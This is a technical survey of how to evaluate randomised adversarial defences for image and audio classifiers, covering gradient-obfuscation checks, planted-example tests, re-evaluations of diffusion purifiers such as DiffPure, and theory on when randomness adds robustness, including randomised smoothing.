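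Randomness makes part of this check less informative. Many gradient-free attacks compare the network's outputs on slightly different images, and random changes between draws can hide the differences. Carlini notes that ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients numerically, may fail when the loss is very noisy. Attacks that use only the predicted label cope better with noise but need many more queries. A gradient-free attack that beats PGD on a random defence is a strong warning that the PGD attack is too weak, but the evaluator learns little if the gradient-free attack loses.

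Transfer attacks avoid this problem because the attacker computes the images on another network. The best choice is a network trained on the same data and as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence. Carlini also recommends trying an adversarially trained network and several networks at once.

Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. If random search does find an adversarial example, such examples are probably common, and a working gradient attack should have found one. When the defence is random, the evaluator has to retest each apparent success on many draws, because a classifier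 that errs on 0.1% of draws will produce about 100 errors in 100,000 tests even if none of the points is adversarial.

Finally, accuracy should stop falling as the evaluator adds steps, random draws and restarts. Carlini recommends at least 1,000 steps and ten random starting points. In his experience, attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 have always converged within 1,000 steps. The strongest attack on the Imagenette defence took more steps than that, so this limit does not hold for every random defence.

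Failing one of these checks is much more informative than passing it, because a weak attack can also pass. On that same defence, the baseline EOT attack had also seemed to converge, though it was much weaker.

### Testing a version without randomness

Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also evaluate a deterministic version of it, for instance one with a fixed seed. Any apparent success of an attack can then be repeated, and changing random draws no longer interfere with gradient-free attacks. The evaluator can also search part of the input space exhaustively.

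Searching every allowed perturbation is impossible because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Lucas and colleagues instead choose between one and six directions in which to change the image. They divide each direction into equal intervals and test every combination within the perturbation budget. With six directions and nine positions in each, the grid has at most 531,441 points. They then run PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

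They tried this on the discontinuous activation defence. They pooled the vulnerable images found by all the methods and measured what share of them each method had found.

| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

On the undefended network, PGD found every vulnerable image with ten starts. On the defended network, it found fewer than the grid did even with 20 starts, and fewer than random points did with a single start. Evaluators can run this check without knowing how the defence interferes with gradients, but it covers only a tiny fraction of the permitted changes. A defence could also mislead PGD in the full space but not in the few directions chosen for the check.

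### Planting adversarial examples

The checks above look for signs that an attack has gone wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more direct test. It alters the network so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then runs the attack. If the attack cannot find them, there is no reason to trust its result on the original network.

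The test treats each image separately.

1. Sample many random points well inside the budget around the image, and at least one point at the edge of the budget.
2. Pass the image and all these points through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another.
4. If the new layer separates the classes perfectly, keep it. Otherwise, skip this image.
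5. Run the original attack on the altered network, starting from the image, and record whether it finds an input in the second class.

Each edge point is an adversarial example by construction, because it lies within the budget and the altered network gives it a different label from the one it gives the image. The earlier layers are unchanged, so anything in them that disrupts the gradient still does so. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

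The evaluator also tries random points, about as many as the number of queries the attack makes. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy. Using more inner points or fewer edge points makes it harder. Moving the boundary between the classes closer to the edge points also makes it harder, because fewer inputs then count as adversarial. On one defence, the strongest of three attacks still succeeded every time as the boundary moved closer, while the two weaker ones succeeded less often.

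Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations were all too weak. It flagged 11 of them, including two that nobody had broken before. One of these was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues with a claimed robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its original attack found a planted example for only 4% of images because a programming error changed the network's behaviour during the attack. Correcting the error and increasing the attack from 20 to 75 steps raised the test score to 100% and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

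The other defence uses a detector to reject images that look suspicious. Its inventors tested it with an attack that targeted only the classifier. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector reduced robustness from the claimed 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two evaluations. In one, the attack was sound, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label. On images that the network already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the error. The altered network always classifies the starting image correctly, so this mistake made no difference in the test. For the other defence, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

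They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences still failed the test, so stronger attacks on those defences may exist.

A randomised defence would need a modified version of this test, because the features that reach the last layer change with each draw. The evaluator would have to train the new layer on features from many draws, then confirm on new draws that the starting image stays in its class and that the planted examples cause errors on most draws. Otherwise, a strong attack might fail only because the planted examples worked on few draws.

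### An audit of oscillatory predictive learning

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported high robust accuracy for a network trained without adversarial examples. Its method, oscillatory predictive learning (OPL), uses units that behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit has a direction on a circle and repeatedly adjusts it in response to the image and neighbouring units. The network first learns to predict the features of one altered view of an image from another view, and then to assign labels.

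OPL's units start in random directions, so evaluating it poses the same problem as evaluating a randomised-input defence, even though OPL does not transform the input. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD used five restarts and averaged over five draws per step.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
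| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack, random mode, 20 draws | 76.63% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 81.81% |
| PGD images computed on a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

OPL resists these attacks far better than an ordinary network such as a standard ResNet-50, which kept 0.31% accuracy under AutoAttack's random mode. The attack program can work against OPL, since it reduced a network with four-dimensional oscillators to 0.03%. However, the two-dimensional version, the only one that appears robust, could still have misleading gradients.

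PGD passes the step-count check reasonably well. Accuracy fell by 1.90 points when the number of steps rose from 10 to 20, and by only 0.41 when it rose from 50 to 100. Habibi and colleagues take the steady decline as a sign of informative gradients, but the weak EOT attack on the Imagenette defence showed a similar decline.

They also point out that Square Attack did worse than AutoAttack, as expected if gradients are informative. This is again weak support, because a randomised network makes query-based attacks less effective.

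The white-box attacks on OPL fail the check because a transfer attack was stronger. Adversarial images computed on an undefended ResNet-50, without access to OPL's weights, left OPL with 70.59% accuracy. That was about six points less than either white-box attack left, although those attacks could use OPL's gradients. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 0.5, PGD left 82.11% accuracy and the transferred images left 78.52%. Under that limit, increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.21 points, so PGD had levelled off even though a stronger attack was possible.

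Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the accuracy further and that the AutoAttack result should not be read as a worst case. Their headline figure is nevertheless 76.63%, which they compare with 71.29% for the best earlier random defence in their table. Their lowest measured figure for OPL, 70.59%, is below that earlier result. This does not show that the earlier defence is better, because that defence was not tested against the same transfer attack.

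Even 70.59% is probably too high as an estimate of robust accuracy, because the white-box and transfer attacks may have fooled the network on different images. If the network still misclassifies the images it gets wrong without an attack, combining the transfer attack with 100-step PGD would reduce accuracy to between about 60% and 70.6%, depending on how many images both attacks fool it on.

The failed check also affects the claim about predictive pretraining, the first stage of OPL's training. Under AutoAttack, pretraining appeared to raise robust accuracy by 11.65 points, from 64.98% to 76.63%. The oscillator network without pretraining passes the transfer check, because its accuracy on transferred images was 67.05%, higher than under AutoAttack. Comparing the lowest measured accuracy for each network reduces the gain to 5.61 points, about half of what was claimed.

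The AutoAttack score of 76.63% has a standard deviation of 0.76 points across five separately trained networks. This does not measure how much the score would change if the finished adversarial images were tested on new random draws. Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's default settings and report no separate score on new draws. If 76.63% counts every error made during the attack, the same images might score higher on new draws, which would suggest that the attack had stopped too early.

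A version of OPL trained without randomness scored 76.81%, close to the main result, so randomness is probably not the main source of OPL's apparent robustness. However, the random version used for comparison also differs in having four-dimensional oscillators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness. The paper's list of trial runs also includes two random networks with identical listed settings, one with 75.85% robust accuracy and the other with 30.13%. Until someone explains that difference, it is hard to tell which features of the method produce the high scores.

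Habibi and colleagues do not report several tests that take little compute: a one-step attack, an increase in the budget to see whether accuracy falls to zero, and a test that changes only the number of draws. AutoAttack used more draws than PGD, but it is also a different attack, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the number of draws. The version without randomness suits AutoAttack's standard mode, a grid search and the planted-example test because its results would be repeatable.

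A stronger transfer attack would also be easy to run. A ResNet-50 is quite unlike OPL, while the five OPL networks trained for the main result are much closer substitutes for one another. An attacker could compute adversarial images on four of them and test those images on the fifth, or start PGD from the images that already transfer and keep any that still fool the network.

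## Evaluating defences that add noise and remove it with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. A diffusion purifier defends an ordinary classifier by adding noise to the incoming image to mask the attacker's perturbation, then removing the noise with a diffusion model before the image is classified. These defences are harder to test than random crops or rotations because their random transformation is a long computation through a large network.

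### How diffusion purification works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It first computes

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · e,

where e is Gaussian noise, an independent normally distributed number for every pixel value, and a lies between 0 and 1. A smaller a means more noise. DiffPure then runs a pre-trained diffusion model from this noise level back to zero. At each step the network estimates the remaining noise, and the program removes part of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The classifier needs no retraining.

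For CIFAR-10, the usual setting gives a ≈ 0.90. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models normally use for pixel values, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while a perturbation of 8/255 becomes at most 0.06. The noise at a typical pixel value is about five times as large as the perturbation, but it does not hide the perturbation, because the perturbation's effects add up across all 3,072 values of the image, as with FGSM, whereas those of the noise mostly cancel. If the loss were linear and every gradient entry had the same size, the perturbation would change the loss by about ten times as much as the noise typically does. The defence therefore also needs the denoising steps to remove the perturbation.

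Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes the distributions of attacked and unattacked images less alike. But too much noise also destroys the object in the picture, and the theorem does not show that any intermediate amount protects a given image. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the original. This bound is smallest when no noise is added, and it then equals the size of the perturbation. It limits the damage that purification can do, but it does not prove that purification removes any of the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often weaken or redirect it.

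DiffPure adds random noise to the image at the start and again at each denoising step. DDIM, a different sampling method, leaves out the noise at each step. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that DiffPure kept 47.98% accuracy under attack with the usual random denoising and 37.50% with DDIM, although DDIM was slightly more accurate on unaltered images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes from attacks in a deterministic setting that these defences rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions, and do little to remove perturbations.

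### Why attackers look for shortcuts

One purification can take dozens of network calls. To backpropagate through them directly, the attacker has to store the intermediate results of every call, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of calls. An attack with EOT also has to run the whole purification forwards and backwards for every random draw at every attack step.

Sun and colleagues report that DiffPure takes 3.9 seconds to purify one CIFAR-10 image on an A100 graphics processor, and 9.0 seconds for an ImageNet image. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs 4,000 purifications. At 3.9 seconds each, that takes about 4.3 hours for one CIFAR-10 image and 92 days for a test set of 512, without counting the backward passes. Processing many images and draws together is much faster, but the amount of computation explains why evaluators have used approximate gradients.

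| Gradient | How the attacker computes it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with recomputation | Stores the image after each network call and reruns the calls one at a time on the backward pass | None beyond rounding, if the rerun uses the same random values |
| Adjoint method | Solves a second equation that carries the gradient back along the denoising path | The numerical solver retraces the path only approximately |
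| Shortened chain | Backpropagates through a purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps | The gradient belongs to a similar but different purifier |
| One-step approximation | Uses a single step in place of the whole path | The gradient leaves out how earlier steps affect later ones |
| Identity (BPDA) | Takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image | The gradient leaves out the purifier's effect on the attacker's changes |

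Recomputation saves memory but requires roughly one more forward pass. Nie and colleagues chose the adjoint method because its memory use does not grow with the length of the chain. They note that its gradient closely matches the true one if the solver's numerical error is small. If the error is large, the solver drifts from the images that the defence produced and computes the gradient at other images.

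A simple example with two pixel values shows how badly the identity approximation can fail. Suppose the purifier replaces both values with their average, and the classifier's gradient at the purified image is (3, −1). An attacker using the identity gradient raises the first value by ε and lowers the second by ε, which leaves the average and therefore the loss unchanged. The true gradient through the purifier is (1, 1), and raising both values by ε increases the loss by 2ε. Extra steps and random draws don't help an attacker who uses the identity gradient, because the error is the same every time.

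Real purifiers are less extreme, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that BPDA with the identity is much less effective against diffusion purifiers than against blurring and JPEG compression. Blurring and JPEG compression change an image little, so the identity approximates them fairly well, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to unattacked images.

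The evaluator has to score the finished images on the real defence, with all of its diffusion steps, whichever gradient the attack uses. The best estimate of the defence's accuracy under attack at a given budget is then the lowest accuracy that any of these attacks produces, even if that attack used an approximate gradient.

### How DiffPure's reported accuracy fell

According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They claimed an advantage of up to 5.44 percentage points over the best adversarially trained networks. The inventors of earlier purifiers had mostly used black-box attacks or approximate gradients, so this test was more rigorous. But Lee and Kim (2023) showed in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*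 that the test still greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a shortened chain. Their standard PGD attack took 200 steps, with 20 draws per step, on 512 images. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint | 74.38% |
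| AutoAttack | Shortened chain | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Shortened chain | 46.84% |

Under PGD with EOT, changing the gradient lowered accuracy by 27.54 points. With the same kind of gradient, accuracy was almost 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. An evaluator who corrected only the gradient or only the choice of attack would still have reported accuracy above 60%.

The accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input, fell further, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD with a shortened chain. Lee and Kim found the same problem with the adjoint method in SODEF, a defence that does not use a diffusion model. With adjoint gradients, SODEF seemed to raise the classifier's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%. With direct backpropagation, robust accuracy was 49.28%, lower than without the defence.

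Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT instead of AutoAttack, using exact gradients if memory allows and a shortened chain otherwise. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, argues that the re-evaluations of DiffPure were also flawed. It says that the shortened chain does not give the full gradient, and that another group computed the full gradient by recomputation but used too few steps or draws.

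*DiffAttack* (2023) reports that purifiers with a short diffusion process are vulnerable, and that a moderate length gives the best robust accuracy. It says this is partly because attackers can compute gradients more easily through a short process. If so, some of the accuracy measured at moderate lengths comes from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Longer processes also add more noise, so comparing lengths cannot by itself separate the effect of the noise from the effect of harder gradient computation.

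*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) uses a different type of perturbation. According to *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), the attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes and uses a measure of perceived similarity to keep them inconspicuous. A denoiser tends to leave such changes in place because they look more like natural image content than noise. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps and 20 draws per step, a version of DiffPure scored 0.0%. This result does not replace the 46.84%, because DiffBreak can change pixel values by more than 8/255. It shows that DiffPure does not protect against a kind of change that a real attacker could use, although Nie and colleagues had presented resistance to unforeseen attacks as an advantage of purification.

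### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have followed Lee and Kim's recommendations unevenly. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) uses PGD with EOT as its hardest test but averages over only five draws, with a five-step denoising chain in the attack. Sun and colleagues stayed much closer to the recommended settings, using 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10, 20 draws per step and a shortened chain.

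Sun and colleagues' method uses a second network to estimate how far each image lies from ordinary ones, and adds more noise to images that look unusual. On CIFAR-10, this raised DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images from 89.71% to 93.29%. Robust accuracy rose only from 47.98% to 48.63%, which is about as much as the figures vary between runs. The attack accounted for the random draws, the long gradient path and the new rule for choosing the noise. It did not need to imitate any averaging, because the defence classifies each image after a single purification.

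The same experiments support Lee and Kim's ranking of attacks. DiffPure kept 81.90% accuracy under BPDA with the identity and 66.73% under AutoAttack's random mode. GDMP kept 36.72% under PGD with EOT, whereas Lee and Kim reported 24.06% for nominally the same attack. Differences between the two versions of the defence might explain the gap, but 36.72% may also be too high. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues took only 20 steps, a tenth as many as on CIFAR-10, so their ImageNet figures are weaker evidence.

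Huang and colleagues, whose purifier varies the noise according to an image's frequency content, used only 100 gradients per image, compared with 4,000 in the CIFAR-10 attack by Sun and colleagues. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, DiffPure correctly labelled 86.52% of 512 unaltered images and 85.55% under PGD with EOT. This is a difference of only five images, so the attack hardly tested the defence. Their classifier was CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, so the result is not directly comparable with Lee and Kim's. But the classifier cannot explain the high score, because CLIP without a purifier was only 2.15% accurate under PGD. BPDA reduced DiffPure's accuracy slightly more than PGD did, to 84.96%, whereas Lee and Kim found PGD more effective than BPDA when they used a longer attack.

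TARO, the purifier that Wesego and Rooshenas propose, replaces the denoising chain with repeated small corrections to the image. For each correction it adds noise at a low and a high level and removes each with one network call. This gives a fine estimate u_f, which keeps detail but perhaps some of the perturbation, and a coarse estimate u_c, which loses more of both. TARO then moves the image towards

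u_c + γ(u_f − u_c),

where the constant γ controls how much fine detail returns.

The main test used PGD with 20 steps and 20 draws per step, and the defence also used 20 draws for each answer. The attack was therefore adapted to the randomness, but it used a single step to approximate the gradient through the repeated corrections. It also averaged gradients over the draws, which need not match the gradient of the defence's averaged answer. Wesego and Rooshenas also ran AutoAttack with EOT on 128 images, backpropagating through the whole process. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. AAOpt is an earlier purifier that includes a model of typical adversarial perturbations, and the last row adds this model to TARO.

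| Purifier | PGD with EOT, one-step gradient | AutoAttack with EOT, full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO, two noise levels | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO with the perturbation model | 86.91% | 87.50% |

Plain TARO had the highest accuracy of the three in the main test and the lowest in the stricter one, where it lost 17 points. With 128 images, the 95% confidence interval is about eight points either way, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall. The two tests also differ in the attack as well as the gradient. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD against DiffPure, so PGD with the full gradient might lower all three figures further. For plain TARO, 71.09% is still a much better estimate than the 88.27% from the main test.

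Their paper also describes a programming error that makes this kind of purifier look robust. Suppose that a purifier repeatedly updates an image z by

new z = z − η · G(z),

where G is the gradient of some measure of how unnatural the image looks and η is a step size. For a single pixel value, the derivative of this update is 1 − η · G′(z). In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, the default setting returns G as a constant. The derivative of every update is then 1, and so is their product. The attack appears to backpropagate through the entire defence but is really BPDA with the identity, and averaging over more random draws does not correct it.

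Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, which uses CLIP to purify images by optimisation. The reported accuracies of its two versions under AutoAttack were 91.1% and 88.0%. Restoring the missing derivatives reduced both to 0.0%. Huang and colleagues had measured 90.04% for CLIPure in their own comparison, which suggests that their attack had the same error or a similar one.

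Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, use purification to protect detectors that distinguish synthetic speech from real recordings. Their system purifies each recording lightly and compares the detector's scores before and after. If the score falls by more than a set threshold, the system purifies the recording strongly. Otherwise it passes the original to the detector.

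Their measure is the equal error rate, which is the detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it rejects. A lower rate is better for the defence. The rate was 4.25% for the AASIST detector and 4.33% for RawGAT-ST when attackers ignored the purifier and could change each sound sample only up to a fixed limit. An adaptive attack with the same limit raised the rates to 25.00% and 13.33%, mainly by keeping the change in score just below the threshold for strong purification. The system then strongly purified only about a third of the attacked recordings, compared with more than 90% when attackers ignored the purifier.

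The adaptive attack used 20 steps with eight random draws per step, on 120 fake and 120 real recordings. Its forward pass included the draws and the threshold, but it did not follow the gradient through the purifier, which it treated as the identity instead. On images, that omission overstated DiffPure's robustness by more than 30 points. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws might weaken their defence, and an accurate gradient might too. Their comparison with simpler defences also favours their system, because the identity is usually a better approximation for a filter than for a diffusion model. Even so, their system did worse on AASIST than rounding the sound samples to fewer levels, which gave an error rate of 16.67% under attack.

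### Whether cost is a defence

Huang and colleagues say they limited their attack to keep the computation manageable, and Kayhan and Yan give a similar reason. On AASIST, one run of Kayhan and Yan's system takes about six seconds for a recording that needs only light purification and 48 seconds for one that needs both stages. The 160 runs in their attack therefore take between 16 minutes and about two hours per recording, not counting the backward passes. An attack with 4,000 runs would take between seven hours and more than two days.

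Even if few attackers would use this much computation, an attacker may need only one success, as with BaRT, and two days on a single graphics processor is a small obstacle to someone who wants a particular forgery accepted. The defence also requires extra computation, because the defender must purify every input from every user. Better attacks can reduce the computation an attacker needs, as when a shortened chain made the attack on DiffPure both faster and stronger than BPDA or the adjoint method had suggested was possible. For these reasons, Athalye and colleagues' objection to capping the attacker's computation applies here too, and a figure obtained with 20 steps describes only attackers who stop there.

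An evaluator with little computing time can test fewer images instead of weakening the attack. With an accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about four percentage points either way for 512 images and about nine for 128. Readers can calculate this uncertainty from the number of images, and the sampling error is as likely to make the defence look too weak as too strong. A weak attack always makes the defence look too strong, and the size of that error is unknown until someone runs a better attack.

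## Whether randomness adds robustness against an adapted attack

A random defence can keep some accuracy under attack for two reasons. A perturbation that fools the classifier may exist but take more computation to find, because the random draws make the gradient noisy. Or different draws may require conflicting changes to the image, so that no permitted perturbation fools the classifier on all of them. Extra computation overcomes the noise but not the conflict, and conflict was the obstacle in the four-pixel example with a safety margin of 6ε.

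### When draws conflict

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact measure of conflict. They treat each draw as a separate deterministic classifier and the defence as a mixture that picks one of them at random for each answer. For a given image, let V be the probability of picking a classifier that some permitted perturbation fools, and let S be the highest error probability that any single perturbation can cause. The difference V − S is the matching penny gap, named after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They prove that

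error of the mixture = average error of its members − average gap,

where each error rate is for the best possible attack on that classifier.

In the four-pixel example with a margin of 6ε, an attacker can fool the classifier under either draw, but no single perturbation fools it under both, so V = 1, S = 0.5 and the gap is 0.5. With a margin of 3ε, one perturbation works under both draws and the gap is zero. The gradients are the same at both margins, so divergent gradients alone do not show that draws conflict.

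This matters for defences such as DRIFT, whose training makes the gradients through its four filters point in more different directions. Suppose the four gradients are at right angles to each other and equally long, the losses are linear, and the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change. Fooling all four filters then takes a change only twice as long as fooling one. Under these assumptions, randomness doesn't protect an image if an attacker can fool a single filter with less than half the budget.

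Even with a positive gap, the mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the average member's error rate and the best member's. If the members err on 60% of attacked images on average and the best errs on 50%, the average gap has to be more than ten percentage points. Otherwise the defender would do at least as well by using the best member every time.

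### Mixing two classifiers

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) make a stronger claim for randomness in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, where they prove that a random mixture of classifiers can outperform any deterministic classifier. The defender finds the best attack on the original classifier, then builds a second classifier that responds as well as possible to that attack. The mixture uses the original most of the time and the second occasionally.

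In their illustration, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training protects five of these but exposes four others, leaving seven vulnerable. An equal mixture of the two classifiers leaves two of the original eight fully exposed. Attacks on the other six, and on three newly exposed points, succeed half the time, so the expected number of successful attacks is 6.5.

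The theorem assumes two classes and an attacker who does not randomise. It also imposes a penalty λ on the attacker, either for each input changed or in proportion to the size of the change. With the per-input penalty, the companion's weight must be below λ. An attack that fools only the companion then succeeds too rarely to outweigh the penalty, so the attacker does not use it. Standard robustness tests impose no such penalty. As λ approaches zero, so does the companion's maximum allowed weight, and the proof does not cover λ = 0.

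Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a companion network 20% of the time. Under 100 steps of PGD, the mixture had 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. The attack computed the exact average over the two networks, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference.

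The 55% accuracy is still too high if the main network in the mixture was as vulnerable as the one tested alone. An attacker could ignore the companion and fool the main network on 58% of images. The mixture would then classify those images correctly at most 20% of the time, so its overall accuracy could not exceed 42% + 0.2 × 58% = 53.6%. The attack on the mixture was apparently weaker than an attack on its main network alone.

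Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, say that later work found the existing methods for building such mixtures more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed. They do prove that a mixture is at least as robust as its worst member. They also give an example in which averaging two members' scores, instead of picking one member at random, produces a classifier less robust than either member.

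### When a deterministic classifier does as well

With only two classes, randomness gives no robustness advantage to a defender who can use any deterministic classifier. Let h(x) be the probability that a random classifier assigns x to class 1. For any threshold α between 0 and 1, the defender can build a deterministic classifier that assigns x to class 1 exactly when h(x) is above α. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of these classifiers, averaged over all thresholds, is no higher than that of the random classifier, so at least one of them must do as well.

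For example, suppose an attacker can make half of the draws err on every image, but never more than half. The random classifier is then right half the time. A threshold just below 0.5 assigns every attacked image to class 1, while a threshold of exactly 0.5 assigns them all to class 0. The defender can pick the threshold that favours the more common class and be right at least half the time.

The result fails with three or more classes. Suppose there are three equally likely images, one from each class, and an attacker can turn any two of them into the same altered image, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared image a single label. At most one original can get the correct label on both of its shared images, so robust accuracy is at most 1/3. A random classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability, which gives every original a worst-case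 accuracy of 1/2.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study such cases for discrete data distributions in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* and conclude that randomness can play a crucial role. However, the example needs altered images that lie within the budget of two different classes, and these should be rare if the budget is small enough that people still recognise the picture. For photographs, the more practical argument for randomness is that the networks people can train are far from the best possible classifiers, and a mixture might make up for some of their faults.

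Even then, the defender may not need a fresh draw for each answer. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a defender can choose a set of random values in advance and always take a majority vote over the predictions they produce. With enough values, this deterministic classifier has a worst-case loss closely related to that of the random one, and its protection does not depend on keeping the draw secret.

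### Training the network to tolerate the transformation

Most random transformations lower a network's accuracy, so defenders usually train it on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes the protection. If the random transformation never changes the network's answer, an adversarial example that fools the network without the transformation also fools it with the transformation.

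The paper illustrates the argument with inputs that are single numbers. One class is normally distributed around +1 and the other around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier labels each input by its sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1, which pushes many inputs over the boundary. Training then moves the boundary to 1 to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas for an attacker who can move the input by 0.5 and a defence whose random number has a standard deviation of 1.

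| Version | Right without attack | Share of those still right under attack | Right under attack, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no training | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, after training | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random shift, training and voting | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which counts only inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack. The defence helps at first on that measure, but training and voting then remove the gain. The defence never improves robust accuracy in the usual sense, which is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. The apparent gain arises because the random shift makes the classifier get fragile inputs wrong before any attack, which excludes them from the middle column.

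The matching penny gap explains why. In this model the attacker pushes the input towards the boundary whichever number the defence draws, so the same direction of attack works against every draw. The mixture therefore cannot beat its best member, the undefended classifier.

Experiments on Imagenette showed a similar pattern. With up to six BaRT transformations and a budget of 8/255, fine-tuning on transformed images raised accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Fine-tuning also made targeted attacks work much more often against strong Gaussian noise, where they had almost never worked before.

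These results do not rule out a defence whose random draws conflict. Gao and colleagues suggest dividing a task into independent parts that are each enough to give an answer, such as different frequency bands of a spoken word. If the defence chose among them at random, an attacker would need a single perturbation that defeats every part.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a random defence that labels an image by majority vote over copies with added Gaussian noise. For each image, it gives a radius within which provably no perturbation can change the label. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues trace the method to Lécuyer and colleagues and credit Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, among others, with refining it.

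Suppose that the network gives the true label on a fraction p of noisy copies, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. An attacker then changes the image by a Euclidean distance r. The attacker does best when the network's correct answers all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the change goes straight towards it. Even then, the fraction of correct answers is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

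where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This stays above one half, and the true label wins the vote, as long as

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. No attack can change the label within that distance, even with unlimited computation and full knowledge of the defence. The radius thus gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

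The defender has to estimate p from a finite number of draws. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the true label, a 99.9% confidence lower limit for p is about 0.87, which shrinks the radius to 0.28. The guarantee is statistical, since one such limit in a thousand may be too high.

The proof works because the same noisy image could have come from the original or from the altered image, so the network's answers on noisy copies of one limit its answers on noisy copies of the other. Random crops and resizes do not give the two images shared copies in this way, because a crop of the altered image usually still contains the attacker's changes and matches no crop of the original. The proof therefore gives no radius for those defences, however many crop and resize patterns they use.

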